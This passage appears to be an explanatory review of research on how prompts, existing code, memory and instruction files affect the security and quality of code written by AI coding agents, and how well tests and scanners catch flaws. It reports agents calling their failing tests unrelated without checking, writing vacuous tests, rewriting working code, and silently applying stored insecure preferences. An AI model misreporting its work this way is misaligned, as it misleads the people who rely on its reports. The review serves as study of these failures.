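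Andročec then ran the same set of scanners on all the applications. Some inspected the source code or checked the libraries for known vulnerabilities, and others probed the running site. They reported about 20 problems per application without the security paragraph and between 13 and 14 with it. Adjusted for the tool, programming language and application complexity, the rate ratio was 0.65 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.71), or 35% fewer reported problems. The reduction was similar for both tools. It seemed smaller for complex applications than for simple ones, but the data are too uncertain to establish this.

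These figures count scanner reports, and Andročec did not check whether anyone could exploit the reported problems. More than half of the reports came from a passive scan, which examines a site's responses without attacking it. Most of the improvement was in problems that a passive scan detects, such as weak cookie settings and missing security headers, which give the visitor's browser instructions such as not to display the page inside another site. The security paragraph explicitly requested secure cookie settings and security headers. The improvement therefore partly reflects agents following a checklist similar to the scanners' own.

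Scanners also reported fewer high-severity problems in the agents' own code, with 103 in the 200 applications built without the paragraph and 54 in the 200 built with it. This is better evidence of real improvement, though the counts still depend on what the scanners can recognize. Scanners are unlikely to notice, for example, that one customer can read another's records.

The experiment also cannot measure what share of the applications were both functional and secure. Andročec checked whether the 400 applications started, and 386 did, but not whether their features worked. If the longer prompt caused an agent to break or omit a feature, the scanners could have found fewer problems for that reason alone.

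### The libraries that came with the requirements

Adding the security paragraph roughly doubled the number of outside libraries each application declared, from about three to more than six. Some of these libraries had no purpose. In 38 pairs of applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 17 of the versions written without the paragraph included a library for logins or sessions, compared with 36 of those written with it. The agents apparently treated "hash passwords" as a request for a feature rather than a rule for any passwords the application might have.

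Libraries can have vulnerabilities too. High-severity warnings about libraries rose from 198 to 344, which more than offset the decline in warnings about the agents' own code. Before this larger experiment, Andročec had run a pilot with 12 programs that gave the opposite impression, because the versions with security instructions had no high-severity problems.

Andročec points out that the number of warnings per library did not rise, which shows that the agents did not choose worse libraries on average. An owner still has to deal with all the warnings, but the total probably overstates the danger. The additional warnings concerned the tools that three packages use to compile themselves during installation, and a website's visitors may have no way to reach those tools.

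High-severity library warnings varied greatly with the choice of package. Among the applications written for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on a server, the 12 that used only alternatives needing no compiling had none. The 67 that used at least one of the packages with compiling tools averaged 5.1. This comparison is only suggestive, because 11 of the 12 applications without warnings came from Claude Code. One of the packages with compiling tools is `bcrypt`, and the security paragraph recommended the bcrypt method for hashing passwords. That wording may have led agents to choose the package of the same name, although another package, `bcryptjs`, also meets the requirement. Andročec suggests naming suitable libraries in the prompt, but the experiment did not test this.

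The security paragraph also made the prompt longer and the applications larger. The median build time rose from 180 to 350 seconds in Claude Code and from 129 to 168 seconds in Codex. The experiment had no control paragraph of the same length on another subject, so it cannot separate the effect of the security requirements from that of a more detailed prompt.

### How the list fits with other experiments

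In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), Deng, Fan and Meng made 360 runs with different agent programs, models and prompts. According to Andročec, they recorded whether a known vulnerability reappeared when an agent reproduced the software, which is a more specific measure than the number of scanner reports. Andročec also reports that small changes to the prompt were the most effective remedy they tried.

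The other studies that Andročec reviews have mixed results. Tony and colleagues found that security-focused prompts substantially reduced reported weaknesses in short Python programs. Kharma and colleagues tested five models in four programming languages and found that prompts changed which weaknesses appeared but did not significantly reduce the total. On the server applications in BaxBench, a general security reminder helped reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but not other models. This supports the view that a reminder's effect depends heavily on the model.

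Andročec offers a different explanation for the weak results in SusVibes. An agent that builds an application from scratch chooses its cookie settings, headers and error messages, so the instruction can still influence those choices, while an agent that adds a feature to an existing project inherits most of them. This is a reasonable explanation for cookies and headers, but it cannot be a general rule, because two-thirds of Wu and colleagues' tasks ask for a function or a few files inside an existing project, and their reminder produced large gains overall.

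None of these experiments compares a general sentence with a detailed list on the same tasks. The argument for a list is that it can include requirements the agent would otherwise leave out. But a fixed list also includes requirements that don't apply, so Andročec recommends choosing the requirements for each application.

### Requests for good design

Orlanski and colleagues tested whether instructions can also improve design, using three OpenAI models on the 196 stages of SlopCodeBench. In their standard prompt, they asked for a program that "100% solves the specification" and told the agent that this was all it needed to do.

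One alternative, called "anti-slop", tells the agent to group related functions and to avoid "god functions" (functions that do far too much), deep nesting, trivial wrappers, unnecessary comments and variables used only once. The other, "plan-first", tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it is correct and then improve the code. It also repeats most of the anti-slop instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of planning.

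| Model | Prompt | Strict rate | Core rate | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 57.1% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 62.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 61.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
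| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 63.3% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 63.3% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts reduced erosion and verbosity for every model, and the anti-slop prompt reduced them more. With that prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had less erosion than the human repositories' average of 0.34.

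The paper's abstract puts the reduction in initial verbosity and erosion at "up to a third", which is about right for verbosity but too low for erosion. Verbosity fell by 28% to 36% under anti-slop. Erosion fell by 34% to 58% over the whole run, and the paper's summary of its prompt experiments reports a reduction of up to 62.3% in initial erosion.

Even with the instructions, quality worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per stage, and according to the abstract, the rate of decline did not change. GPT-5.4 with anti-slop was an exception, as its code was cleaner at the end than at the start. For the other models, code declines at a similar rate with or without the instructions, so the program that starts cleaner stays cleaner by roughly the same margin. The instructions therefore still help after several stages, but the owner will eventually need to have the code reorganized.

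The anti-slop and plan-first prompts raised the cost per stage by an average of 12.1%. They also lowered the strict rate, the share of stages at which a program passes every test so far, by an average of 2.4 percentage points for anti-slop and 3.6 for plan-first. Most of this loss came from GPT-5.5, which passed 29 stages with the standard prompt, 18 with anti-slop and 16 with plan-first. The size of the loss is uncertain because each combination was run only once. Core rates, which cover only stated behaviour, fell by up to 3.6 points with anti-slop and rose slightly with plan-first.

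As with Andročec's security paragraph, the instructions overlap with the measurements. Avoiding "god functions" lowers erosion almost by definition, and single-use variables are among Orlanski and colleagues' examples of verbosity. The results show that agents can follow a style guide, but neither they nor the strict rates are evidence that the code became easier to extend.

The anti-slop list also warns against extra defensive checks that are "abnormal". A check that a file name stays inside the document directory is defensive, so an agent might leave it out to keep the code short. Orlanski and colleagues did not test security, so this is only a possible conflict between short code and security. A user who wants both could add to the prompt that the warning does not apply to checks on data from outside the program.

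### Threats, flattery and urgency

People also pressure agents, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because they are in a hurry. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared a plain request with eight other wordings based on research into how people influence one another at work. These included flattery, an offer of credit, an appeal to friendship and two threats. The threats began "I am not asking you; you must complete this task" and warned of "very negative consequences" if the work fell short.

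The researchers collected about 180,000 answers from five open-weight models, which anyone can download. About 123,000 were solutions to short programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, and the rest were repairs to real projects from SWE-bench Verified. For most models, they collected three answers to each prompt but used only the first in their significance tests, so those tests used far fewer than 180,000 answers.

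On the puzzles, threats led to fewer correct solutions than the plain request did, and to more warnings from Bandit, a static analysis tool for Python. Both effects were small. The researchers measured them with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The largest differences between wordings were 0.25 for correctness and 0.30 for security warnings. No form of persuasion produced significantly more correct code than the plain request.

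The security result has limited significance because it concerns low-severity warnings about puzzle solutions, which attackers have no reason to target. The paper's main illustration is also unconvincing. It contrasts a faulty program, written for a request that included a threat, with a supposedly correct one written for the plain request. Both are meant to find the smallest number of letters left over when dictionary words are removed from a string. For the string "abcd" and the words "abc" and "cd", the "correct" program as printed returns two, but removing "abc" leaves only one letter.

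On the real projects, the wording had no significant effect on correctness (p = 0.45) or security warnings (p = 0.60). The only effect of threats was longer code (*d* = 0.21). These tasks are more realistic than the puzzles, so the null results deserve at least as much attention as the effects on puzzles. The null results do not rule out a small effect, since the models often failed to produce valid code for these tasks.

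The abstract attributes the harm to "urgency", but the threatening prompts contain no deadline. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues came closer to testing haste in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). They gave five OpenAI models 164 short Python problems with three levels of urgency: none, a request for thoroughness and accuracy, and a message about a production outage that put the user's job at risk. They combined these with three output formats (plain code, JSON or XML) and three roles (none, a developer or a senior expert), which made 27 prompts. Each model answered every problem once for each prompt, giving 22,140 answers in total.

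The study mainly examined whether such instructions do more harm together than their separate effects would predict. It used this measure, in which each effect is the change in the success rate when the prompt contains only that instruction:

interaction = actual success rate − (success rate with none of the instructions + effect of format + effect of role + effect of urgency)

Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems from a plain prompt. Having to answer in JSON lowers that rate by two points, while the expert role and the urgent message each raise it by one. Adding these changes gives a predicted rate of 80% for all three together. If the model solves 70%, the interaction is −10 points.

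For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, combining all three instructions reduced success by 3 to 12 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The largest extra drop, 12.2 points, was for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert role and the request for thoroughness rather than the message about an outage. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were resistant to this effect. A small reasoning model, o3-mini, did better when required to use a structured format.

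Neither study tested a frontier agent. Deaconu and colleagues used models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, and the OpenAI models Jadhav and colleagues used are all several generations old. The models in both studies also had to answer without running their code, whereas an agent can run its code and correct a hasty mistake. Jadhav and colleagues did not measure security. Since threats bring no benefit, there is reason to leave them out of a prompt. But the results do not suggest that a current agent will give a hurried user insecure code.

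### One request written three ways

The ZIP importer from the first section can show how these findings apply to an ordinary task. The bare request is:

> Let users upload a ZIP archive and add the documents in it to the library.

A hurried user might write:

> I have a demo in an hour and my job depends on it. Let users upload a ZIP archive and add the documents in it to the library.

A user who states the relevant policies might write:

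> Let users upload a ZIP archive and add its documents to the library. The code must be secure as well as functional. People may import documents only into their own department's collection, and documents marked confidential must not appear in search results for anyone outside that department. Archives may come from outside the company, so do not trust anything in them, including the file names. An import must never change a file outside the document directory. Do not put document text in logs or error messages. If any file in the archive is unacceptable, import none of them, leave the library and the search index unchanged, and tell the user which file caused the problem.

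The evidence does not support a confident prediction of how results would differ between the bare and hurried requests. The hurried request resembles the outage message in Jadhav and colleagues' study. In the closest evidence on real projects, Deaconu and colleagues found that threats had no significant effect on correctness or security warnings. The result could change if the user also wrote "skip the tests" or "don't worry about edge cases", because those phrases remove requirements from the task instead of only making the tone more urgent.

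The evidence is strongest for the general request for security in the third version. A similar sentence substantially raised the rate of secure solutions for three of the four models that Wu and colleagues tested, including for path handling, the category that Zip Slip belongs to. The warning about file names should help further because it directs the agent to a specific malicious input. Wang and colleagues' experiment with hints supports this, although their most effective hints also described the correct response in detail.

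There is less evidence that stating the access policy helps. Agents seldom protect information when nobody has told them who may see it, and a general reminder hardly changes this. Stating the policy should help because it supplies the missing information, but none of these experiments tested that by attacking the finished program. Andročec's security paragraph required access control, but the scanners could not show whether the agents had implemented it correctly.

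The instruction about failure is an ordinary functional requirement, and agents usually meet these when a specification states them, as the functional rates of around 90% in Wu and colleagues' tasks show. Without the instruction, the agent has to choose between importing the acceptable files and rejecting the whole archive. The CodeThread results suggest that later code may depend on that choice.

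Writing the third version takes some thought but little technical knowledge. Someone who has never heard of Zip Slip can still know things about the company that the agent doesn't, such as which documents are confidential, where archives come from and what should happen when an import fails. The general reminder can then prompt the agent to apply what it already knows about common coding flaws, which the user may not know about.

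The policies also apply to this feature, which avoids the main drawback of Andročec's fixed paragraph. They do not mention password hashing, because the website already has accounts and the importer has no reason to handle passwords. A user could add "do not install new libraries without asking", but Andročec lists a ban on new libraries among the variations still to be tested.

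## How existing code shapes what the agent writes

Coding agents copy patterns, including insecure ones, from a project's existing code. On real C and C++ projects, agents wrote secure code 35 percentage points less often when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. Instructions in the prompt reduce this copying of flaws, called vulnerability propagation, but don't stop it.

### The same task beside good and bad code

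Sun and colleagues measured the effect in two experiments. In the simpler one, agents built 24 small web services from specifications, each in four programming languages, for a total of 96 tasks. The project either had no other services or had up to five finished ones that the new service did not need. The researchers had prepared two working versions of every finished service, one with flaws such as SQL injection or badly protected passwords and one without those flaws. Hidden tests then checked whether the new service worked and whether attacks on it succeeded.

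Insecure neighbouring services lowered the share of attempts that were both functional and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours. The loss ranged from 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbours raised the share by an average of 4.4 points, and by 9.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These effects are small, since 3.4 points is about ten of the 288 attempts each model made in each condition. But each effect had the same direction for all three models, even though the task never required them to open the other services.

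The other experiment used five open-source projects in C and C++, including the video library FFmpeg and the smart-card software OpenSC. The researchers removed a piece of code that had once contained a memory-safety flaw and had the agent rewrite it from a short description. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary protection and one where it did not. An attempt counted as secure if the project compiled and a known exploit failed.

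All five models wrote secure code less often when the similar existing code was insecure. The drop averaged 35.4 percentage points and ranged from 25 to 49. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% secure to 42%. Each model made 100 attempts per version, so chance cannot explain differences this large, although they come from only 20 pairs of tasks.

The average probably overstates the effect on ordinary work. Sun and colleagues started with 1,507 known flaws and kept only tasks where the project contained closely similar code, which many programming tasks lack. The 35.4-point difference is also between good examples and bad ones, not between good examples and none. The same difference for the web services is 7.8 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger in C and C++ because agents had to use the surrounding code to complete those tasks.

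When the neighbouring services had only types of flaw that did not apply to the new service, the new service's security changed little and in no consistent direction. The agent therefore seems to copy the particular mistakes that fit its task rather than become careless in general.

### How a missing check spreads

One of the OpenSC tasks shows how this happens. The missing code builds the path of a file on a smart card by adding two bytes to an existing path. The path is stored in an area of memory with a fixed size. If that area is already full, the new bytes overwrite whatever comes after it, and the program may crash. OpenSC has a similar function for another kind of card, MyEID. In simplified form, its secure version looks like this:

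```c
if (p->len >= SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2)
    return SC_ERROR_INTERNAL;
p->value[p->len++] = high_byte;
p->value[p->len++] = low_byte;
```

The `if` statement stops the function when there is no room for two more bytes. The insecure version of the project lacks this check.

GPT-5.6 Sol read the MyEID function in both versions of the project. When the function had the size check, the agent wrote that it was applying the block "verbatim", and the exploit failed. When the check was missing, the agent copied the remaining lines, and the exploit crashed the program. The task description never mentioned the size limit, so the MyEID function was the agent's main clue that a check was needed.

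Copying the function was a sensible way to get the feature working, and a human programmer might well have done the same. The agent's mistake was to treat the project's existing code as safe to copy, even though agents can usually spot such flaws when asked to review the result.

### Three instructions about existing code

Sun and colleagues repeated the tasks with one of three short instructions added. The table shows how far each model's secure rate in C and C++ fell when the similar code was insecure:

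| Instruction | Loss in points, across five models |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 |
| Follow the project's structure and code style | 39 to 55 |
| Be careful with existing code, or follow security best practice | 11 to 32 |

Asking the models to follow the existing style made both good and bad examples more influential. GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbouring code in the web-service tasks doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points, while secure neighbouring code helped all three models more than it did without the request. People often make this request to get good design, but it can harm security in a project with unsafe examples.

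The cautious instruction told agents to be careful when using existing code and not to "bring in bugs from it". In the web-service tasks, it removed the harm from insecure neighbouring code for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. But secure neighbouring code helped all three models less than it did with the style instruction. This is probably because the warning doesn't identify any bugs, so an agent can follow it by relying less on all existing code, which also makes it miss the checks in the good examples.

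The security instruction asked agents to "follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities". It improved results in C and C++ whether the similar code was secure or not. GPT-5.6 Sol produced secure solutions in 100% of attempts when the similar code was secure, but in only 68% when it was insecure, up from 42%. The security instruction narrowed the difference between secure and insecure similar code more than the cautious instruction did for GLM 5.3 and the two Claude models, while the cautious instruction worked better for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

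### What agents search for

A good example can help only if the agent finds it. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied this with 145 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 51 projects. For each task, security experts marked the safeguards in the existing code, such as a function that checks permissions. They also marked insecure examples, code that handles the same untrusted input without protection. The researchers examined 1,305 runs by two agent programs, SWE-agent and Claude Code, powered by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

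The agents searched mainly for code related to the feature. They named something functional, such as a file format, in 71% of their search queries and a security concept in only 9%. They came across the relevant safeguard in 27% to 36% of runs, depending on the agent. On tasks where the project contained an insecure example, they came across that example in 43% to 51% of runs. Yu and colleagues point out that unprotected code for a similar feature closely resembles the task, whereas a safeguard often looks quite different and is in a separate part of the project.

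The agent produced working, secure code in 34.5% of runs where it saw and used the safeguard, 15.8% where it saw the safeguard but did not use it, and 12.7% where it never saw it. These figures don't prove that finding the safeguard caused the higher success rate, because safeguards may be easier to find on easier tasks.

Yu and colleagues also ran controlled tests in which they chose the code that a model received. Adding missing safeguards to that code raised the rate of working, secure output by 5.9 percentage points. In another test, they kept the safeguards but inserted one insecure example from the same project. The share of programs that worked but were open to attack rose by 6.3 points, compared with 0.6 points when they inserted irrelevant code of the same length. This suggests that a model given both secure and insecure examples doesn't reliably follow the secure ones.

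When the researchers gave safeguards neutral names, the rate of working, secure code fell by 3.1 points, so a descriptive name such as `check_permission` probably helps a model recognize what the function is for. Giving models about 118,000 tokens (word fragments) from the project made their programs work more often but, unlike choosing the right code, did not make them more secure.

One task came from OpenEMR, a medical records program in which any logged-in user could once amend a patient's record. The new code had to check a permission that appeared only in the code for a different page, while the most similar pages had no check. The models wrote no secure solutions in 18 attempts when they saw only the file they were editing, and at most three with any method that searched for functionally relevant code. With general security advice, they wrote one. Some of the resulting programs checked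 only that the user was logged in, while others required administrator rights, which shut out clinicians who should have had access. When the researchers supplied the code containing the correct permission, 12 of the 18 attempts succeeded. Four of the other six checked the permission only after processing the request.

### Insecure preferences in an assistant's memory

Stored preferences can have a similar effect to bad examples. Some chat assistants save a user's preferences and apply them in later conversations, so a shortcut the user requested once while debugging can reappear in finished software.

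Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, tested this with ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok on 194 short programming tasks. For each task, they told the assistant to remember that the user preferred a particular insecure method "for ease of debugging", then requested the program in a separate session. The stored preferences raised the vulnerability rate for every assistant and programming language, by 2.7 to 50.3 points. For example, ChatGPT normally encrypted a text with a fairly safe method. After storing a preference for ECB, a method that can leave patterns in the original text visible, it used ECB and gave no warning.

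The assistants seldom said that the stored preference had influenced their answers. On the Python tasks, ChatGPT mentioned the preference in 2.3% of its answers and Gemini in 10.3%. When the same preference appeared in the request instead, both assistants mentioned it in more than half of their answers and warned about vulnerable code far more often.

With stored preferences, the share of vulnerable answers that included a warning rose slightly, from 22.0% to 27.6% for ChatGPT and from 13.9% to 15.2% for Gemini, though most still had none. Chen and colleagues conclude that stored preferences make assistants less likely to give warnings, because the vulnerability rate rose faster than the warning rate. But the warning rate counts only vulnerable answers, so its slower rise does not mean that warnings became less likely.

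Storing a different preference never overwrote the old one, but storing a direct contradiction did in ChatGPT. Gemini kept both entries, but its code then became about as secure as it had been without the memory. Asking for secure code reduced the average vulnerability rate by 20 to 34 points but made ChatGPT's programs work less often. A filter that checked preferences before the assistant stored them caught all the risky entries in the test without this drawback.

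The experiment is close to a worst case, because each preference named the flaw the task could produce. The assistants were also partly doing what the user had asked. The versions of ChatGPT and Gemini date from 2025, and none of the four systems was tested as a coding agent. Even so, people who use an assistant's memory for programming have good reason to check it for old debugging shortcuts.

### Whether agents obey instruction files

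Of the projects with instruction files such as AGENTS.md examined in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 98.2% include at least one rule in those files. About half of the projects mention checking the work before declaring it done, which is the most common specific subject.

Agents follow many of these rules but not all. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) used scripts to check individual instructions against 6,541 code changes by agents in 268 projects. The agents complied more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or never. This split may look sharper than it is because half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, and about a quarter to only one, where compliance can only be 0% or 100%. The study contains little evidence on security, which accounts for only 1.5% of the instructions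 considered checkable.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that an agent followed a simple instruction less often as it wrote more code during a session. Varying the configuration file's length from 25 to 500 lines made no detectable difference. For rules that must always hold, the study recommends reminders during the session and automatic checks.

Controlled experiments have found no clear effect of instruction files such as AGENTS.md on whether agents complete their tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects. Compared with having no file, files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and files written by an AI model lowered it by 2, but neither difference was statistically significant. The AI-written files increased costs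 by more than 20% on average, and the developers' files by up to 19%. The agents did act on the files. They used the package-management tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the higher cost.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found that context files had no measurable effect on success in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. But with only 17 tasks, the experiment had a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. Khatri examined the near misses and found that the agents had made design or implementation mistakes that information about the project would not have prevented.

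Both experiments judged the code by functional tests, so they don't show whether instruction files improve security or design. A rule about where to check permissions could be valuable without helping the code pass any functional tests. Gloaguen and colleagues name security as a subject for future work and advise developers to limit the files to requirements that an agent cannot learn from the project's other documentation.

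### When the instructions and the code disagree

An instruction file can strongly affect how an agent writes code even if it doesn't affect how often the agent succeeds. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention while all the existing code used another. For example, a file might ask for progress messages through `print` in a project that had switched to a logging tool. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project.

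When the outdated file conflicted with the existing code, the agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually still followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu think this happens because the model receives the file as an instruction but the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that malicious text in a web page or document cannot take control of an agent.

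The researchers then added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agents to follow the existing code whenever it conflicted with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. With this instruction, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, stopped rewriting working code and passed every test.

That sentence solves the problem of outdated files, but it could also lead the agent to copy more vulnerabilities from existing code. If a file requires a permission check and the older pages lack one, an agent told to prefer the existing code may leave the check out. This is an inference from the experiment by Sun and colleagues, since Xu and Wu tested only ordinary conventions. A user could limit the sentence to things like naming and structure, and add that security rules in the file always take precedence.

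The same result also suggests a use for instruction files. If agents give a written rule more weight than the code around it, a specific rule such as "Every page that changes a patient record must first check the amendment permission" might stop them from copying an unprotected page. None of these studies tested a security rule this way.

### Fix the examples, then ask for consistency

Together, these experiments support a particular order of work, though none tested the whole order. Suppose the ZIP importer's project already has `uploads.py`, which handles single uploads and checks each file's destination, and an older program, `legacy_import.py`, which writes files without that check.

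The bad example needs fixing before the agent starts on the new feature. This step has the strongest evidence, because the C and C++ experiment changed only the similar code and the agents' results changed with it. An owner who cannot read the code can give an agent a separate task, such as "Find every place where the program saves a file under a name that came from a user, and check whether the file could end up outside the document directory." The owner can then have the agent repair what it finds.

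If nobody can fix a piece of bad code yet, marking it with a warning is a weaker alternative. Earlier research that Sun and colleagues cite found that models can reproduce mistakes even from commented-out code, and that telling them to ignore faulty code only partly prevented this. Deleting unused bad code is therefore safer than leaving it in with a warning.

The next step is to name the good example, since an agent searching on its own may find only the bad one. Once the agent has a safe model to copy, a request for consistency can help security as well as design. The addition to the task might read:

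> Save each file from the archive with `save_upload` in `uploads.py`, which checks that the file stays inside the document directory. Follow the structure and naming in `uploads.py`. Do not copy anything from `legacy_import.py`, because it lacks this check.

Unlike a general warning to be careful, this instruction tells the agent which code to trust and which to avoid. The finished importer still needs testing, because agents in the study by Yu and colleagues did not use the relevant safeguard in 41% of the runs where they came across it.

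## What automated tests, scanners and AI reviewers catch

Automated tests, scanners and AI reviewers all miss a large share of the flaws in agent-written code. Agents' own tests pass almost as often on faulty code as on sound code. A scanner missed 40% of exploitable programs even with rules chosen for the flaw in question. In a test on real pull requests, the best AI reviewers found about a third of the known defects.

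### The project's existing tests

A project's existing tests usually run first. They can show that a change broke something that used to work, but they often don't run the new code. According to *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), existing tests ran 61.5% of the executable lines that agents changed in Java projects and only 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. A test can also run a line without checking its result, so these figures probably overstate how much of the new code the tests check.

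The ZIP importer would have this problem, because a project that has never handled archives has no test that opens one. Evidence about new code has to come mostly from new tests, which the agent often writes itself.

### Tests that agents write for their own code

An agent bases its code and its tests on the same understanding of the task. Suppose the owner of the document library wants the importer to reject any archive that contains an unacceptable file, but the agent thinks the importer should skip that file and import the rest. Its code skips the file, its test checks that the file is skipped, and the test passes. Similarly, an agent that never thinks of malicious file names will not reject them in its code or try them in its tests.

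In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a passing result can be trusted. They gave ten agents 73 features to build, each in two to ten stages, and each stage extended the agent's own earlier code. The agents could write and run any tests they liked. Hidden tests then checked the new behaviour requested at each stage, and the agents never learned the results.

| Stages | Share that passed the hidden tests |
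|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% |
| Agent's last test run passed | 52.7% |
| Agent's last test run failed | 45.2% |
| Agent's last test run passed, but the previous stage was faulty | 24.5% |
| Agent's tests covered every stated requirement | 54.9% |
| Agent's tests covered only some requirements | 42.1% |

The agents finished 73.8% of stages with a passing run of their own tests, but those stages did only slightly better than average on the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5, the most successful agent, passed the hidden tests about as often after its own tests failed (68.1% of stages) as after they passed (68.6%).

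In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. In only 23 of those 321 stages had it checked this by running the same test on the starting code. A user who sees such an explanation can ask the agent to run that check, which takes little effort.

Covering every requirement helped, but a test can cover a requirement and still expect the wrong result. Wang, Wu and colleagues found 239 stages where the code failed the hidden tests even though the agent's own tests covered every requirement and passed. No fault in the previous stage could explain these failures. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of them. The hidden tests seem to have been fair, since in a sample of 60 of these stages, the behaviour the code got wrong always appeared in a specification or followed from one or from the existing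 code. Most of the researchers work for Tencent, which makes one of the ten agents.

Some tests can hardly fail at all. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) calls a test vacuous if it still passes after someone replaces the tested function with an empty one. This invented test for the ZIP importer is vacuous:

```python
def test_import_archive():
    import_archive("sample.zip", root)
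    assert search_index is not None
```

The test passes even if `import_archive` does nothing, because the search index exists either way. Claude Code had the highest average rate of vacuous tests of the three agents in the study. It typically wrote more than seven times as many tests as the human developers, but each covered only 2.2 lines of the program, compared with 8.5 for a human test and 11.6 for one by Codex. It also took 8.5 times as long as Codex for each planted bug that its tests caught.

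Agents also rely heavily on mocks, which are simple stand-ins for real components, according to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026). A mock disk that accepts every path would hide the importer's flaw, because the test would never write a real file outside the document directory. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found weak assertions in human tests too. Agents used them somewhat more often, but the gap was smaller than the researchers had expected.

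### Scanner verdicts compared with working exploits

Static analysis doesn't depend on the agent's understanding of the task, so it can catch flaws that the agent's tests miss. Yu and colleagues measured how well it catches such flaws in 28,984 programs that six models wrote for tasks based on real vulnerabilities. All the programs had passed their functional tests. The researchers scanned each program with CodeQL and Joern, then attacked it with a working exploit.

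| | Exploit succeeded | Exploit failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scanner raised an alarm** | 13,167 | 1,901 | 15,068 |
| **Scanner raised no alarm** | 8,778 | 5,138 | 13,916 |
| **Total** | 21,945 | 7,039 | 28,984 |

The scanners found 13,167 of the 21,945 exploitable programs, or 60%. They missed the other 8,778, shown in the lower left, including some with off-by-one errors in data size checks. A clean report was weak evidence of security here, since 63% of the programs without an alarm were exploitable.

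The 1,901 programs in the upper right are apparent false alarms, though some of these alarms may be correct. When the researchers tested 40 tasks with variants of the exploits, the variants worked against 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original attack.

Of the scanners' alarms, 87% concerned programs that the exploit could break, a high figure largely because 76% of all the programs were exploitable. The scanners also flagged 27% of the programs that resisted the attack, which matters much more when most code is sound. If a team made 1,000 changes and 50 contained a flaw, a scanner with the same rates would find 30 of the flaws, miss 20 and raise about 257 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct. The scanners' false-alarm rate was lower, at 13%, on the official repaired versions of the original software, but that rate would still produce about four false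 alarms for every correct one.

The researchers also made the scanners' job easier than usual. They ran only the rules for the type of weakness each task involved and counted only alarms connected to the rewritten code. A team that doesn't know which flaw to expect has to run many more rules.

Most of the work in using a scanner is sorting through its alarms. An agent could help by trying to confirm each one with a working exploit.

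### The case for scanning every change

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a study by DryRun Security, which sells code scanning. Three agents built two applications through 30 pull requests, and DryRun's own product reported security problems in 26 of them. A count from the company's own scanner is weak evidence of how often agents write vulnerable code, but the study makes a reasonable case for scanning each pull request rather than only the finished application. In its first pull request for a game, Claude left a destructive operation open to users who had not logged in, and the flaw remained at the end of the project.

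DryRun also recommends scanning the whole codebase, because some flaws are hard to see in a single change. For example, every application contained code to limit repeated requests, but no agent had connected it to the rest of the program.

FeatureArc independently supports checking early, although its tests cover function rather than security. Agents got a stage's new behaviour right in 70.2% of cases when the previous stage had passed its tests, but in only 22.6% when the previous stage was faulty. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a faulty one, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

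### When a model checks its own work

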